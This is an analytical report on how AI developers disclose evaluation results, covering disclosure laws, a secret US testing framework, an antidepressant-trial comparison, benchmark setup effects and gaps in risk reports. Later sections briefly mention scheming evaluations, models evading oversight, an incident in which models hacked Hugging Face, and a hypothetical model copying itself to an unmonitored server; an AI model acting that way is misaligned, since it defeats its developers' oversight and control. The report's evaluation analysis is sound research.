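The voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, offers developers a recognized way to show that they comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. Companies that sign the safety chapter agree to give the AI Office a detailed report on each model, normally by its release. In the 2025 Index, companies that signed the Code scored slightly higher than those that didn't. This is poor evidence that the Code made them more open, because most of the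 difference came from subjects such as usage policies, and the companies had submitted their reports before the Code was final.

Under all three laws, officials learn more than the public does, and none guarantees anyone outside the developer the means to repeat a test. The laws can also miss dangerous models, because they use the computing power used in training as a rough measure of danger. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models less advanced than the leading ones, may eventually pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

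### The unpublished US testing framework

The US federal government's arrangement is voluntary and mostly secret. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told officials to create a classified process for testing how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners, which the government helps choose. The order states that it doesn't authorize mandatory licences for new models.

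Officials finished the framework by the August deadline but did not publish it, so the public knows about it mainly from leaks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it covers only closed models (those the public can't download) that have "state-of-the-art" capabilities and pose a risk to national security. The framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or what counts as a national security risk. Officials also encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the one they plan to release, which would reduce the risk of testing a checkpoint that differs from the final product.

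The order classified the benchmark and the threshold, but not the framework. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), a White House official defended not publishing it, saying the government wouldn't necessarily "broadcast" material to the world just because it was unclassified. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) found that much of the industry outside the talks didn't know which models the framework covered or who the trusted partners were.

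On September 1, the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to federal records unless an exemption applies. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) presents the group's argument that the executive branch is in effect choosing which companies can release their products, without oversight from Congress or the public. According to the executive order, the government is not licensing releases. Outsiders can't judge whether a developer could refuse the review without consequences, because they can't read the terms.

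The government's first response was to send 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, went through them and found nearly everything of substance blacked out. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to a few key records, and the two sides reached an agreement in September. On October 30, the government nevertheless declined to release any of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the list of what it withheld, which came to 60 pages:

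- the framework itself, seven pages long and dated July 31, which the government withheld partly on grounds of national security;
- a seven-page draft of the executive order, which the government identified as its record of the legal authority for the framework;
- 28 messages to AI companies naming the trusted partners cleared for early access to a model, which the government said it had derived from the companies' confidential customer lists.

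Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these grounds in the documents it reviewed in early November. The national security exemption applies only to properly classified records, which seems to conflict with the official's remark in August. Some of the secrecy is easier to justify, because attackers could use published hacking tests and developers could train their models on them. Neither concern explains why the public can't know which kinds of models the government reviews, which companies take part, or what they agree to.

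Secrecy about who takes part also removes an easy way to put pressure on companies that don't. If the government published a list of the companies that submit their models, customers could ask the others why they didn't. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objects that the public can't judge the quality or relevance of the government's benchmarks either. The framework may well improve the government's knowledge of dangerous models, but so far it has added almost nothing to what outsiders can check.

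### What a regulator's files revealed about antidepressants

Drug trials offer unusually good evidence on the difference between what companies choose to publish and what they are required to report. To sell a drug in the United States, a company must submit its trials, including the plan for each one, to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It has much more freedom over what it sends to medical journals.

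*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), by Erick Turner and colleagues, compared the FDA's verdict on each of 74 antidepressant trials with what journals published about the same trial. The trials covered 12 drugs and 12,564 patients.

| The FDA's verdict | Trials | Published with the same verdict | Published as if positive | Not published |
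|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

Of the 51 trials a doctor could have read in the journals, 48 (94%) appeared positive. In the FDA's files, 38 of 74 trials (51%) were positive. The drugs still beat placebos in the FDA's data, but the journal articles made them look about a third more effective than the full set of trials did.

Doctors had little chance to be suspicious, because few of them knew the missing trials existed. This is the problem Dye described. The 11 trials published as if they were positive show a different problem. In several of them, the authors emphasized a result other than the one the trial plan had named as most important. Requiring companies to publish every trial would not have stopped this if they could still choose afterwards which results to emphasize.

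Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for four newer antidepressants. The FDA considered 15 of the 30 trials negative or questionable. Journals had reported 7 of those 15 accurately, compared with 3 of 36 in the earlier set, and had exaggerated the drugs' benefits about half as much. Between the two sets of trials, leading journals had begun to demand that companies register trials in advance, and a 2007 US law had required companies to register many trials and post their results on a public website. Those changes probably helped, but comparing older and newer drugs can't separate their effects from those of everything else that changed.

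Laws of this kind also need to be enforced. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) checked 4,209 trials whose results were due under the 2007 law in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*. Only 41% had reported by the one-year deadline and 64% had reported at any point, but the government had not fined anyone.

The comparison between drug trials and AI tests has limits. A drug stays the same from the trial to the pharmacy, whereas a developer can change a model the week after a test. Antidepressant trials mostly test whether the drug beats a placebo, while AI developers run thousands of tests for many purposes, most of them too minor to deserve a public record. People could learn how to cause harm from some AI test materials, but not from a failed drug trial. And the FDA can keep a drug off the market if a company doesn't submit its evidence,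 a power that no American agency has over AI models.

The drug companies hid antidepressant trials in which their product did too little. An AI developer has the same reason to hide a poor capability score, but it also has a reason to hide a danger score showing that its model can do too much. So we can't use the antidepressant figures to estimate what share of AI results are missing. But they do show that respectable companies under a strict regulator left most of their unfavorable results out of the journals when they could.

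Turner and colleagues could discover this only because they could read the FDA's reviews. Researchers couldn't do the same with the confidential incident reports and internal risk summaries that developers send to California, or with the results of the federal tests. Regulators can compare what a developer told them with what it told the public, but outsiders have to trust that regulators do so.

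### The case against mandates

Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argue in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012) that disclosure laws can discourage testing. A company can test its product without much fear if it may keep bad results to itself, but if it has to publish whatever it finds, it may choose not to test.

In Dye's example, a developer gains about 22 points on average by testing if disclosure is voluntary, and nothing if it is mandatory. Under voluntary disclosure, a developer that publishes no result gets a price of 33⅓. If it runs the test, it has a one-in-three chance of scoring below that, in which case it stays silent and still gets 33⅓. Otherwise it publishes its score, which averages 66⅔. Its expected price from testing is therefore about 55.6. If the law requires developers to publish any result they have, buyers know that a silent developer has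 none, so they pay the average of 50. A developer that tests can also expect 50.

AI developers also test because they need to know whether a model works and whether it might embarrass them, so a disclosure law is unlikely to stop them from measuring a model's coding skills. The objection that such laws discourage testing is more convincing for expensive tests of rare dangers, which bring in no customers and could end up as evidence in court. A law can address this by requiring developers to run the tests as well as disclose the results, as the EU does, but then officials have to decide which tests are worth running, in a field where researchers often disagree.

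Opponents also worry about conflicting rules. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", so that companies don't face "50 discordant" ones, as quoted in DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). So far, the two state laws give this worry limited support. New York copied most of California's text, and a developer could probably use one system card for both, though it would have to meet different deadlines for reporting incidents. The burden could grow if many more states passed their own versions. A single national law would avoid this, but the federal framework can't replace one because it is voluntary and the public can't read it.

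Even a single law can be a burden if it is vague or broad. New York's governor complained that the original RAISE Act imposed wide obligations "without adequate specificity", according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The libertarian Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objected to that version because it shifted power from the legislature to the executive. The amendments narrowed the obligations but still let the new office write many of the rules. Flexible rules can keep up with the technology, but they leave companies unsure what they will have to do next year.

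Smaller companies would find the paperwork harder to afford, which is why both states impose the main duties only on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Disclosure laws could also lead a company that now publishes a detailed system card to cut it back to the legal minimum, especially if its lawyers worry that any extra sentence could be judged misleading.

A narrower mandate could avoid some of these problems by requiring developers to publish a list of the formal risk tests they had run on each released model, with the date and version tested, and to give a regulator any results too sensitive to publish. The list would reveal no hazardous questions and few trade secrets, and the public could tell whether a developer had withheld a result or had not run the test. But the mandate would also weaken the incentive to test, as mandatory publication does, because a developer that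 listed a test would face pressure to reveal its score. It would therefore work best alongside a short set of tests that every large developer had to run.

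## How much do undisclosed details change a score?

Even if a law required developers to list their tests, readers would need to know how each developer produced its scores. Developers choose which tasks to include, what tools to give the model, how long to let it reason, how many attempts to allow, how to grade the answers and which checkpoint to test. Some of these choices barely affect the score, but others change it by more than the gap between rival models' scores.

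Much of the evidence concerns SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark that OpenAI published in August 2024. It contains 500 real faults from 12 open-source software projects. The model gets a description of a fault and the project's unrepaired code, then tries to fix it. Hidden tests determine whether the fix works. The leading developers routinely quoted a score on it when they launched a model, but they ran the benchmark in different ways.

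| Models | Tasks | Runs averaged | Setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's, from o3-mini onwards | 477 | 4 | Left out 23 tasks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 500 | 5 | Reasoning apparently switched off |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 500 | 25 | Reasoning switched on |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 500 | 5 | Maximum reasoning effort |
| Gemini 3 | Apparently 500 | 10 | Three simple tools, through Google's public service |

### Leaving out 23 tasks

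Suppose a model solves 380 of OpenAI's 477 tasks, a score of 79.7%. Its score on the full benchmark could be anywhere from 76.0% (380 of 500), if it failed all 23 missing tasks, to 80.6% (403 of 500), if it solved them all. A reader therefore can't tell whether it is better than another model that scored 79% on the full set.

The real effect is probably much smaller than that range. OpenAI left out tasks because it had technical trouble running them, according to *Why benchmarking is hard* by Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently. Epoch AI leaves out 16 tasks for a similar reason. Its *SWE-bench Verified* estimates that this changes a score by at most 3.2 points. For GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, the result only changes from 59.9% to 59.8%. A developer that picked its tasks after seeing the results could gain far more, but publishing the list of excluded tasks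 would rule that out.

Averaging more runs makes a score steadier without pushing it up or down. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) analyzed 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified by three models in two harnesses. Scores from a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on which run the researchers picked. The standard deviation, a measure of how far a typical run falls from the average, was more than 1.5 points even at temperature zero, the least random setting.

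If a score's standard deviation across runs is 1.5 points, averaging four runs reduces it to 0.75 and averaging 25 reduces it to 0.3. If two models were each run only once, a two-point lead is therefore weak evidence that one is better. The evidence is weaker still if the leading model's developer ran the test several times and published only the best run.

### Tools, reasoning and memory

On coding tasks, the harness often matters more than any other part of the setup. Epoch AI found that switching harnesses changed scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. A harness can help by giving the model better tools for searching the code or by reminding it to run its own checks before it finishes.

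*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Golev, 2026) found smaller differences when testing two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. Switching harnesses changed a model's pass rate by 0 to 8 points, and only the largest difference was too big to attribute to chance. But the number of tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. Tokens are the fragments of text that models process and developers charge for, so a customer could pay many times more for one of two setups with the same published score.

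A developer can also let the model reason for longer. The software developer Simon Willison recorded OpenAI's SWE-bench Verified scores for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as 76.5% at the "high" reasoning setting and 77.9% at "xhigh". That difference is no larger than the normal variation between single runs. Going from no reasoning to maximum effort probably has a much larger effect, but comparing the scores of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7 can't isolate it, because Anthropic changed both the model and the reasoning setting.

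Even the computer used for a test can affect the score. A model with a sound solution can still fail if the computer runs out of memory. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) compared setups with different amounts of computing resources on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The setup with the most resources scored 6 points higher than the one with the least.

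A six-point difference is large on this leaderboard, where the agents ranked fifth to thirteenth were 5 points apart. *Terminal-Bench leaderboard rankings* compared each agent with the next one down and found that 24 of the 25 gaps were small enough to be noise. The benchmark's maintainers have since adopted Anthropic's method. For version 4.0, they first ran the tasks with far more time, memory and processing power than needed, then set limits that didn't affect the scores.

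Outsiders can also get a lower score by connecting to a model through a different interface than the developer used. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported a 23-point difference on a customer-service benchmark between its own interface and the standard one that many testers use. OpenAI reported gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer interface. If a developer doesn't say which interface it used, even a careful outsider may get a lower score without finding out why.

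Undisclosed details change scores much less on simple question-and-answer tests than on tests in which a model uses tools over many steps. Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, and got average scores between 74% and 80% for one open model. It saw similar variation when it repeated the test without changing anything. Developers' published scores on this benchmark also match those of independent testers.

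### Several attempts and majority votes

In the code-repair example, the model solved 62% of tasks on an average attempt and 78% at least once in four. The gap can be proportionally wider on harder tasks. *SWE-agent* (2024) tested an early coding agent, built on GPT-4, six times on a smaller version of SWE-bench. Each run solved between 17.3% and 18.7% of the tasks, averaging 17.9%. But which tasks the agent solved varied between runs, so it solved 32.7% at least once.

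Google DeepMind's 2025 results changed even more. It reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research skills, but got about 0.72 when it recalculated the score to allow for several attempts.

Whether a single-attempt score or a best-of-several score is more useful depends on whether the user can recognise a correct answer. A hacker who asks for ten ways to break into a computer can try them all and needs only one to work, so for many dangerous skills a single-attempt score understates the threat. A patient who gets ten different answers to a medical question may have no way to choose between them, and for many ordinary uses like this, a best-of-several score overstates the benefit.

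A developer can also have the model answer a question many times and submit the most common answer. Nobody has to know the right answer for this to work. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. With eight votes:

1. The right answer wins outright if it gets at least five votes, which happens 59.4% of the time.
2. The vote is tied at four each 23.2% of the time. If a coin toss settles ties, half of them (11.6%) go to the right answer.
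3. Together, these give the model a 71% chance of being marked correct.

With 64 votes, the chance of a correct answer rises to about 95%, although the model itself has not changed. If the model gives the right answer only 40% of the time, voting lowers its chance of success to 29% with eight votes and 5% with 64. But when the wrong answers are spread among many possibilities, the right one can win with far less than half the vote. Voting often helps for this reason on AIME, an American mathematics competition in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.

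OpenAI has changed its voting method on AIME more than once. It used 64 votes for o1 and eight for o3. By GPT-5, it had apparently dropped voting and let the model use tools. In September 2024, o1 scored 74% with single answers and 83% with 64 votes. A chart of the voted scores would probably understate the progress from o1 to o3, because the older model had more votes. Adding tools for GPT-5 favored the newer model. OpenAI warned in a footnote that readers shouldn't directly compare results with and without tools, but people who copy a score into a chart seldom copy the footnote. The reporting template from Dhar and colleagues would put the prompting method beside the score.

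### Graders that are too lenient

The SWE-bench tests check whether a repair works, but a software project's maintainers also care whether the code is readable and fits the rest of the project. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 changes written by AI models, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one.

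The maintainers also reviewed 47 repairs by human programmers that the projects had accepted years before. They approved only 68% of these, which shows how much reviewers' judgments vary. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with a raw rate of 34% would get an adjusted score of 50%. The models scored about 24 points lower with the maintainers than with the automated tests after this adjustment, and about 35 points lower without it.

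Some of the rejected changes were badly written, while others broke another part of the program or didn't fix the fault. METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of better work, because they had only one attempt and couldn't respond to a reviewer's comments, as a human programmer normally would. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the size of the gap may have changed. But a customer who took a score of 60% to mean that 60% of the model's repairs were ready to use would have been badly wrong.

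### Why OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified

The same benchmark also rejected some correct fixes. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and asked other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that o3 did not consistently solve over 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or instructions for about 82 of the tasks (59.4%).

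The most common fault was that a test required something the instructions didn't mention. In one task, the model had to make a diagram tool read a certain kind of label in Python code. The hidden tests loaded a function called `get_annotation`, so any repair that gave the function another name failed. Other tests checked for features the instructions left out. In one case, the original programmer had fixed three problems at once and the tests covered all three, but the instructions described only one.

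These 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If they were impossible, no model could score above 83.6%, and the best score when OpenAI published its audit was 80.9%. Two months later, a co-creator of SWE-bench wrote in a forum thread posted by kmdupree that Anthropic had reached 93.9%. A model with that score fails only about 30 of the 500 tasks, so it must solve at least 50 of the 82 that the engineers considered faulty. The engineers may have judged some of them too harshly, or the model may have guessed the missing requirements from the style of the surrounding code or remembered them from its training data.

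OpenAI found evidence of such memorization in every model it examined. It used GPT-5 to test GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash on each task, with up to 15 turns of varied prompts meant to draw out memorized details. All three could reproduce the original repair, or exact details of the instructions, for at least some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when given only its ID. While solving another task, GPT-5.2 recalled a setting from a later version of the software. The hidden tests required this setting, but the instructions never mentioned it.

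OpenAI concluded that higher scores on the benchmark increasingly reflected exposure to the tasks during training, but it didn't estimate how many points this exposure added. It audited only tasks that o3 had struggled with, so the 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the other 362. OpenAI may also have had a commercial reason to abandon the benchmark, because Anthropic's models had led it for most of its history, as METR notes. But the tasks are public, so anyone can check OpenAI's examples.

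OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. Reviewers who worked with AI agents found 200 faulty tasks, and a separate group of engineers found 249. Some faults would raise scores rather than lower them, because the tests checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass.

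Faulty tests may distort scores more than rankings. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) found defects in 28 of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks. After repairs, the scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 points, but their order hardly changed. Rankings can be trusted in this way only if everyone runs the same version of the test in the same way. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that every leaderboard publish its audit results, any requirements hidden in the tests, checks for leaked answers and a second score on a cleaner set of tasks.

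### The best of 27 variants

Developers can also test several versions of a model and publish the highest score. Suppose a company has 27 equally good variants, and each one's score is partly luck. If the luck follows a normal distribution, the highest score will on average be about two standard deviations above the variants' true level.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena before it released Llama 4 in April 2025. On Chatbot Arena, users type a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. LMArena, the operator, calculates a rating for each model from the votes. A model rated 20 points above another should win about 53% of their contests.

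Singh and colleagues wanted to know how much luck affects the ratings, so they submitted two identical copies of a model without telling the operator. One copy got 1,052 points and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about plus or minus 21 points, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 11 points. With that much noise, the best of 27 equally good variants would gain about 21 points from luck.

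LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes several of the paper's claims. It correctly points out that the two identical copies scored within each other's margins of error, as expected. But a company allowed to discard the lower score would still have moved up four places.

The two sides also disagree about the size of the gain. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect of testing many variants but gave inconsistent figures, with a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 from 20 in another. The operator replied that Singh and colleagues had chosen the amount of variation arbitrarily. In its own simulation, based on real votes, testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes each raised the score by about 11 points. The best of 50 should be about 2.25 standard deviations above the true level, which implies a standard deviation of about 5 points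 and a gain of about 10 points for the best of 27. The operator's estimate is more convincing than a simulated gain of 100 points, but even 10 points can change a model's rank when its rivals have similar scores.

LMArena also argues that the advantage fades because users keep voting after the launch. If a variant's score is 10 points too high after 3,000 votes, another 3,000 should reduce the error to about 5. LMArena therefore planned to label a score "provisional" until the released model had collected 2,000 new votes, but only if the company had tested more than ten models at once. Singh and colleagues wanted a stricter rule requiring the Arena to permanently publish every score, including those of private variants.

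*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical reply to the simulation, objects that Singh and colleagues mixed up luck with real differences in quality. If one variant is better, testing helps the company find it, which is part of what a benchmark is for. Singh and colleagues also submitted two variants of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, and some of that gap may well have reflected a real difference in quality. Customers benefit from this kind of selection only if the company sells them the variant that scored highest.

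When Meta's Maverick model reached second place on a leaderboard based on user votes in April 2025, users were puzzled because it seemed worse than models ranked below it. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reports that Meta had apparently entered a different version from the one available to users, "optimized for conversationality". Its rating couldn't show how good the released model was, no matter how many new votes it collected.

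Both sides had an interest in the dispute. Several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which develops models ranked on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product. Singh and colleagues say that only some companies knew they could test many private variants. LMArena says it published its policy in March 2024 and lets any company submit as many models as its capacity allows.

### When outsiders score higher

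Outsiders have sometimes exposed weak elicitation by getting higher scores from the same model. This happened with RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks, where the starting code scores 0 and a strong reference solution scores 1. In February 2025, Anthropic reported that its October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.21 on part of the benchmark. METR had already got 0.51 from the same model on the same tasks.

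Anthropic stated that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Its new model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 0.24 in Anthropic's setup, 0.03 more than its predecessor. The difference between Anthropic's and METR's scores was ten times as large as that improvement. A reader who relied on Anthropic's figures could have seen that the new model was slightly better, but would have greatly underestimated what both models could do.

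Retests of Meta's cybersecurity benchmark, CyberSecEval 2, showed a similar problem in 2024. Meta's researchers had found that leading models were poor at exploiting software flaws. Google's security team, Project Zero, then gave models a debugger and a code-reading tool, along with room to reason and several attempts. The top score rose from 0.05 to 1.00 on one group of tests and from 0.24 to 0.76 on another.

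Developers have long since replaced the models in both cases, so the scores no longer matter. But the cases show how large the error can be, and that outsiders with better tools can find abilities a developer's engineers missed.

### When outsiders score lower

A lower score from an outsider is harder to interpret, because the developer may have published an unusually favorable result or the outsider may have used a worse setup. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI had commissioned from mathematicians. In April 2025, Epoch AI tested the released model, which solved about 10%.

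Several differences could explain the 15-point gap. OpenAI had used much more computing power, as it said at the announcement, and perhaps a stronger harness. It had tested 180 problems, while Epoch AI used a later set of 290. The released o3 was also a different version from the one OpenAI had tested in December. OpenAI's figure may well have been accurate for what its system could do at great expense, but it was a poor guide to the product customers could buy four months later. Nobody outside the company can say how much each difference contributed to the gap.

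More recent disagreements are ambiguous in the same way. gu-log's *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (2026) compares GPT-5.1's score of 68% in Epoch AI's harness with the 76.3% that OpenAI reported. For Grok 4, xAI claimed between 72% and 75%, while the independent tester Vals AI got 58.6%, according to Live in the Future. Both articles attribute the gap to the harness. That is plausible, given how much harnesses affect this benchmark, but the testers may also have run the models with different amounts of reasoning or through different interfaces.

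Outsiders' setups can be weaker than the developers'. In February 2026, Epoch AI substantially upgraded its harness, test environments and token limits for SWE-bench Verified, and models scored significantly higher. So some of the earlier gaps between its results and the developers' came from its own setup.

Developers still publish scores that outsiders can't easily compare. In one week around the start of September 2026, Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released new models. Marie (2026) observes in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* that their published results made Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 look like the best coding agent, ahead of GPT-6 and far ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Marie doubts that ranking because the companies disclosed so little about their harnesses, prompts, tools and sampling.

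### Telling weak elicitation from favorable selection

When an outsider gets a higher score than the developer, the model has the ability and the developer's test was too weak to reveal it, unless the model cheated or had seen the answers. When an outsider gets a lower score, someone has to rerun the test with the developer's exact settings to find out why. If the developer's higher score was luck, it will usually fall in the rerun, but if it came from a better harness or more reasoning, it will remain. It will also remain if the developer chose tasks that suited its model, until someone adds the missing tasks, so the outsider needs to know which ones the developer left out.

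Developers publish capability results more readily than risk results, and the same incentives affect how hard they try to get a high score. A developer has good reason to refine the harness, allow more reasoning and pick the best variant for a coding test, but less reason to do so for a test of a dangerous skill. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic gave their models only one attempt at tasks that measured AI research skills, although several attempts would have shown more of what the models could do.

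This doesn't have to involve bad faith, since extra attempts cost money. A customer who buys a model with an inflated coding score will probably notice when it fails at real work, but if a risk score is too low, the first person to notice may be someone trying to misuse the model.

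## Do the published tests cover the capabilities that matter?

A developer could publish the settings behind every score and still mislead readers, because the tests may leave out what matters. Biology tests don't measure hacking ability. If every new model scores close to 100% on a test, readers can't use it to tell which model is best. And a test of the public product can't measure what someone could do with the model after getting past its safeguards.

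### Dangers that the 2025 reports left out

In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce the risks of advanced AI, compared what seven companies had reported about four kinds of danger. These included scheming, in which a model covertly works against people's intentions, and skill at AI research, which could let models speed up their own development. The table shows how much detail the nonprofit found in each report.

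| Company and model | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattacks | AI research | Scheming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude 4 Opus | High | High | High | High |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Moderate | High | High | High, but only on what the model was able to do |
| OpenAI, o3 | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate to high | High, from Apollo Research's tests only |
| Meta, Llama 4 Maverick | Minimal, no scores | Minimal, no scores | None | None |
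| DeepSeek, R1 | None | None | None | None |
| xAI, Grok 3 | None | None | None | None |
| Zhipu AI, GLM-4 | None | None | None | None |

Anthropic devoted 36 of the 122 pages in its system card to these severe risks, OpenAI 16, Google 8 and Meta 1. DeepSeek's 22-page technical report didn't mention safety tests. Google did better by this measure than in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which gave it no credit for risk evaluations, probably because of the Index's rule on timing.

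These ratings measure how much a company wrote, not how good its tests were. Even a detailed report can leave part of a risk untested. Google tested whether Gemini could evade oversight, but not whether it tended to try. A model that could deceive its developer but never does is much less worrying than one that often tries, and readers couldn't tell from Google's report which kind Gemini was. All seven models have had successors, so the comparison describes 2025 and doesn't show what these companies report now.

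Evaluators can also test only for dangers they have thought of. Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of catastrophe from advanced AI. Their 2024 paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, gives the example of a language model also trained on genetic data, which might spot biological threats that no human has noticed. Sometimes an accident reveals a gap in the tests. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its 2026 model, describes a new evaluation based on an incident in which the company's models hacked Hugging Face.

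Models that a company uses only internally are a larger omission. Developers write system cards for releases, so an internal model may be used for months without one. This matters less for misuse by outsiders, because the developer can test a finished model and decide not to release it. But as Barnett and Thiergart point out, a model that acts against its developer's wishes could do serious harm during training or internal use, for example by evading the company's security and copying itself to a server that nobody monitors. A system card published on launch day would come too late to warn anyone, and the summaries that California requires are confidential.

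### From o3's biology scores to its risk rating

Critics of the 2025 system cards had a different complaint about the dangers that companies did cover. The companies published scores and a reassuring conclusion, but usually didn't explain how they got from one to the other. OpenAI's report on o3 is a clear example:

1. **The threshold.** OpenAI would rate a model's biological risk as "high" if the model could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats.
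2. **The scores.** OpenAI reported four tests of knowledge and troubleshooting. On the first, o3 did so well that OpenAI wrote "this evaluation is reaching saturation", meaning that the test was becoming too easy to measure further progress. On the other three, o3 matched human experts or substantially outperformed them.
3. **The conclusion.** OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices in this way. It therefore treated o3 as below the threshold.

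OpenAI didn't explain why a model that did as well as experts on three tests, and had nearly saturated the fourth, still couldn't help a novice. It also didn't say what scores would have led it to the opposite conclusion.

The conclusion may have been right. A beginner might not notice that an experiment had gone wrong, or might describe the problem so badly that even an expert couldn't diagnose it. A model that could answer every written question might still be of little use to that person. But OpenAI's four tests couldn't show whether this was true, because they measured only the model and not beginners using it. In an uplift trial, researchers give two groups of beginners the same task, let only one group use the model, and compare the results. Anthropic included one in its report on Claude 4.

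Anthropic's reasoning had gaps too. It concluded that Claude Opus 4 might have dangerous biological capabilities and that the smaller Sonnet 4 did not, but it didn't explain how its thresholds led to these conclusions. It repeatedly noted that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, but a less capable model could still be dangerous.

The same problem appeared in tests of hacking. OpenAI judged its models safe partly because they couldn't "sufficiently succeed" in professional-level hacking exercises. Its Deep Research system had solved 70% of these exercises without using the internet, and OpenAI didn't say what percentage would be sufficient. Anthropic reported that Opus 4 solved two of four network challenges, while an earlier model solved none. For three larger simulated networks, it reported only that Opus 4 did "generally" better than the earlier model, which had already succeeded on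 two of them. Anthropic still concluded that Opus 4 posed no catastrophic cyber risk.

It is easier for a developer to show that a model is dangerous than to show that it is safe, because a model that completes a task can clearly do it. When OpenAI rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity in 2026, the rating was consistent with the 100% score that OpenAI reported on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. To conclude that a model is safe, a developer has to argue from what the model failed to do.

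### When a failed test rules out a danger

Developers can defend narrow tests by arguing that they don't need to test every part of a dangerous project. If making a certain weapon requires a particular step, and the model can't help with that step, then the model can't get a beginner to the end. Google reasoned this way when it wrote that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not "consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages" of making a weapon. The approach is practical because testing one step is cheaper than testing the whole project, and evaluators can often find a harmless version of the step to test.

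The logic is sound if the user has no other way to complete the step. Suppose a project has five steps. A beginner working alone has a 20% chance of completing each of the first four and a 10% chance of completing the fifth. A model raises the chance on each of the first four to 80% but doesn't help with the fifth at all. If the steps are independent:

- without the model, the beginner succeeds with a probability of 0.2⁴ × 0.1, or about 1 in 6,250;
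- with the model, the probability is 0.8⁴ × 0.1, or about 1 in 24.

The model fails the test of the fifth step completely but still makes success 256 times as likely. If the beginner's own chance on the fifth step were zero, the total would stay at zero however much the model helped with the other steps. So a developer that relies on a bottleneck has to show that its likely attackers can't get past it on their own, by hiring someone who can, or by choosing a method that avoids it. That inability is plausible for an amateur but much less so for a trained biologist who needs help with everything else.

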